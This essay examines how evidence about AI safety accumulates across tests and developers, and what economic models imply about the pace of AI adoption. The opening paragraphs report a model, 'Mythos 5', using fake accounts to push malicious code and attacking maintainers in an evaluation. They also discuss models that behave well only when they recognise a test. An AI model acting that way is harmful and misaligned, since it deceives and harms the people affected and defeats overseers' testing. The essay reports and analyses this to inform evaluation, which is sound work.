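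Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested another reason to dismiss the warning, that Mythos 5 may have thought the maintainers were simulated, as its reasoning suggested, and would never attack people it knew to be real. In simulated versions of the original evaluation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other developers' models, and they advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

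Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. The reason affects how much we can learn from future tests. With a hundred clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate would normally be about 3 percent. If the model recognized 80 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those anyway, only 20 would be informative, and the bound would be about 14 percent.

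How the developer decides whether to restore web access could help show which reading is right. A developer that had learned from the warning would set conditions in advance, such as a low rate of misbehavior in tests that models cannot easily recognize. A few months without incidents would not be a good reason to restore access, because agents without web access have no opportunity to misuse it.

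### Several developers, one limit

A developer can learn from its rivals' releases as well as its own. If a rival's similar model has caused no disaster, that is evidence that the same level of capability is safe. But if the same safety limit applies to every developer, they learn little more about the next level from five successes at one level than from one. Developers who use similar training methods and tests may also miss the same problems.

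When developers count one another's successes as evidence of safety, their small individual steps can add up to rapid collective progress toward the limit. Suppose the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 on a scale of capability. A single developer that raises its capability by 0.02 a year will reach 0.10 after five years, with a 10 percent chance of having crossed the limit. If five developers each take one turn a year, going 0.02 beyond the highest level anyone has safely reached, they will get to 0.50 in the same time. The chance of having crossed the limit is then 50 percent, although each developer has taken only five steps and no single step carried more than a 4 percent risk.

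Developers may also disagree about whether the next step is safe, in which case the most optimistic one decides for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If a step is dangerous and each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one will take it is 41 percent.

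A developer sees its rivals' releases but may never hear about their near misses. Suppose that at a dangerous level of capability, each developer has a 50 percent chance of a near miss. If developers report every near miss, the chance that three developers at that level all report nothing is only 12.5 percent. If they report only 40 percent of their near misses, the chance rises to 51 percent, and their silence is much weaker evidence of safety. The public reports of 2026 were valuable partly because they let other developers learn from a mishap without repeating it.

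The limit may also depend on the total amount of AI activity from all developers. A project's maintainers might catch one malicious submission a week but miss some if they received a hundred. Each developer could test its own agents, find that human reviewers coped with them, and still help to overwhelm those reviewers, so no developer's own safety record would reveal the danger.

Developers who can learn from others also have a reason to let someone else take the risk first. That might make the group too cautious, as in Laiho and colleagues' model, unless the rewards for being first outweigh the benefit of waiting. Axios reports that the leading companies signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier." A shared pace could stop developers from taking turns as described above, but only if the companies agreed on how to measure a step and could check that others were keeping to the pace.

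### What economic models conclude about pace

Economists have asked how quickly society should adopt a technology such as AI while still learning about its harms. Their answers depend heavily on where the information comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, however widely people use the technology. Adoption should then be gradual and typically speed up as confidence grows. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can justify slower adoption, because more productive technology would also do more harm.

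Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) assumes that people discover harms only through use, so they learn nothing by waiting. His model therefore generally favors faster adoption, which reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it after discovering a harm.

A simple example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and any danger has a 30 percent chance of coming to light each year, whether or not anyone uses the technology. After five years without bad news, the chance that it is dangerous would fall to about 4 percent, and no one would have had to risk using it. Suppose instead that only use can reveal the danger, and that the yearly chance of discovering it is proportional to use, reaching 30 percent at full use.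 Five years without any use would leave the estimate at 20 percent, and five years without bad news at a tenth of full use would lower it only to about 18 percent.

Neither assumption quite fits the AISI test. Waiting would not have revealed how Mythos 5 behaved, but a small group of testers found the problem without millions of users, by giving agents a hard task and wide permissions. The more that deliberate tests can reveal, the weaker the argument for adopting AI rapidly in order to learn about it. That argument remains stronger for harms that depend on how large numbers of people use AI, such as its effects on work or education.

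In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning through time and learning through use. They assume that a company cannot undo an increase in the scale of its technology and may know more about the risks than the regulator. They also assume that the company gains more than society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad. Under these assumptions, the policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as new evidence arrives.

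The cap works because it restrains the company only when it wants to go faster. If the company chooses to go slower, it may be keeping its options open in case bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the policies with this guarantee, only an adaptive speed limit would give the regulator no reason to abandon it later. They extend their model to cover another advantage of slower growth, which is that researchers may be able to use the extra time to make the technology safer.

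Applying the result to AI would be difficult. The regulator needs a measure of scale that tracks danger, and the Remote Labor Index example shows how much the apparent size of a step depends on the measure. The model also assumes a single company. If several companies built on one another's successes, together they could advance much faster than the cap allows any one of them to grow.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a tax might not be enough. When harms are rare and extreme, every period without a disaster makes a company more optimistic. The company may become confident enough to continue even though society, with the same evidence, would prefer to stop.

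Suppose that a technology has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster at each stage. The company gains 1 if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is dangerous, so it will continue as long as the chance of danger is below 50 percent. Society also gains 1 if the technology is safe but loses 10 if it is dangerous, so it should continue only if the chance is below about 9 percent. Seven stages without a disaster would bring the estimate that low, but the chance of a disaster during those stages is 24 percent. The company would be willing to go ahead from the start, and each stage without a disaster would make it more confident that the technology is safe.

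A tax that rises steadily with the level of development can fail badly in such cases, because the company may remain just optimistic enough to keep paying it. A hard cap stops the company whatever it believes. If the technology is safe, the cap delays its benefits, so Koh and Sanguanmoo would let the regulator raise the cap as its own evidence of safety improves.
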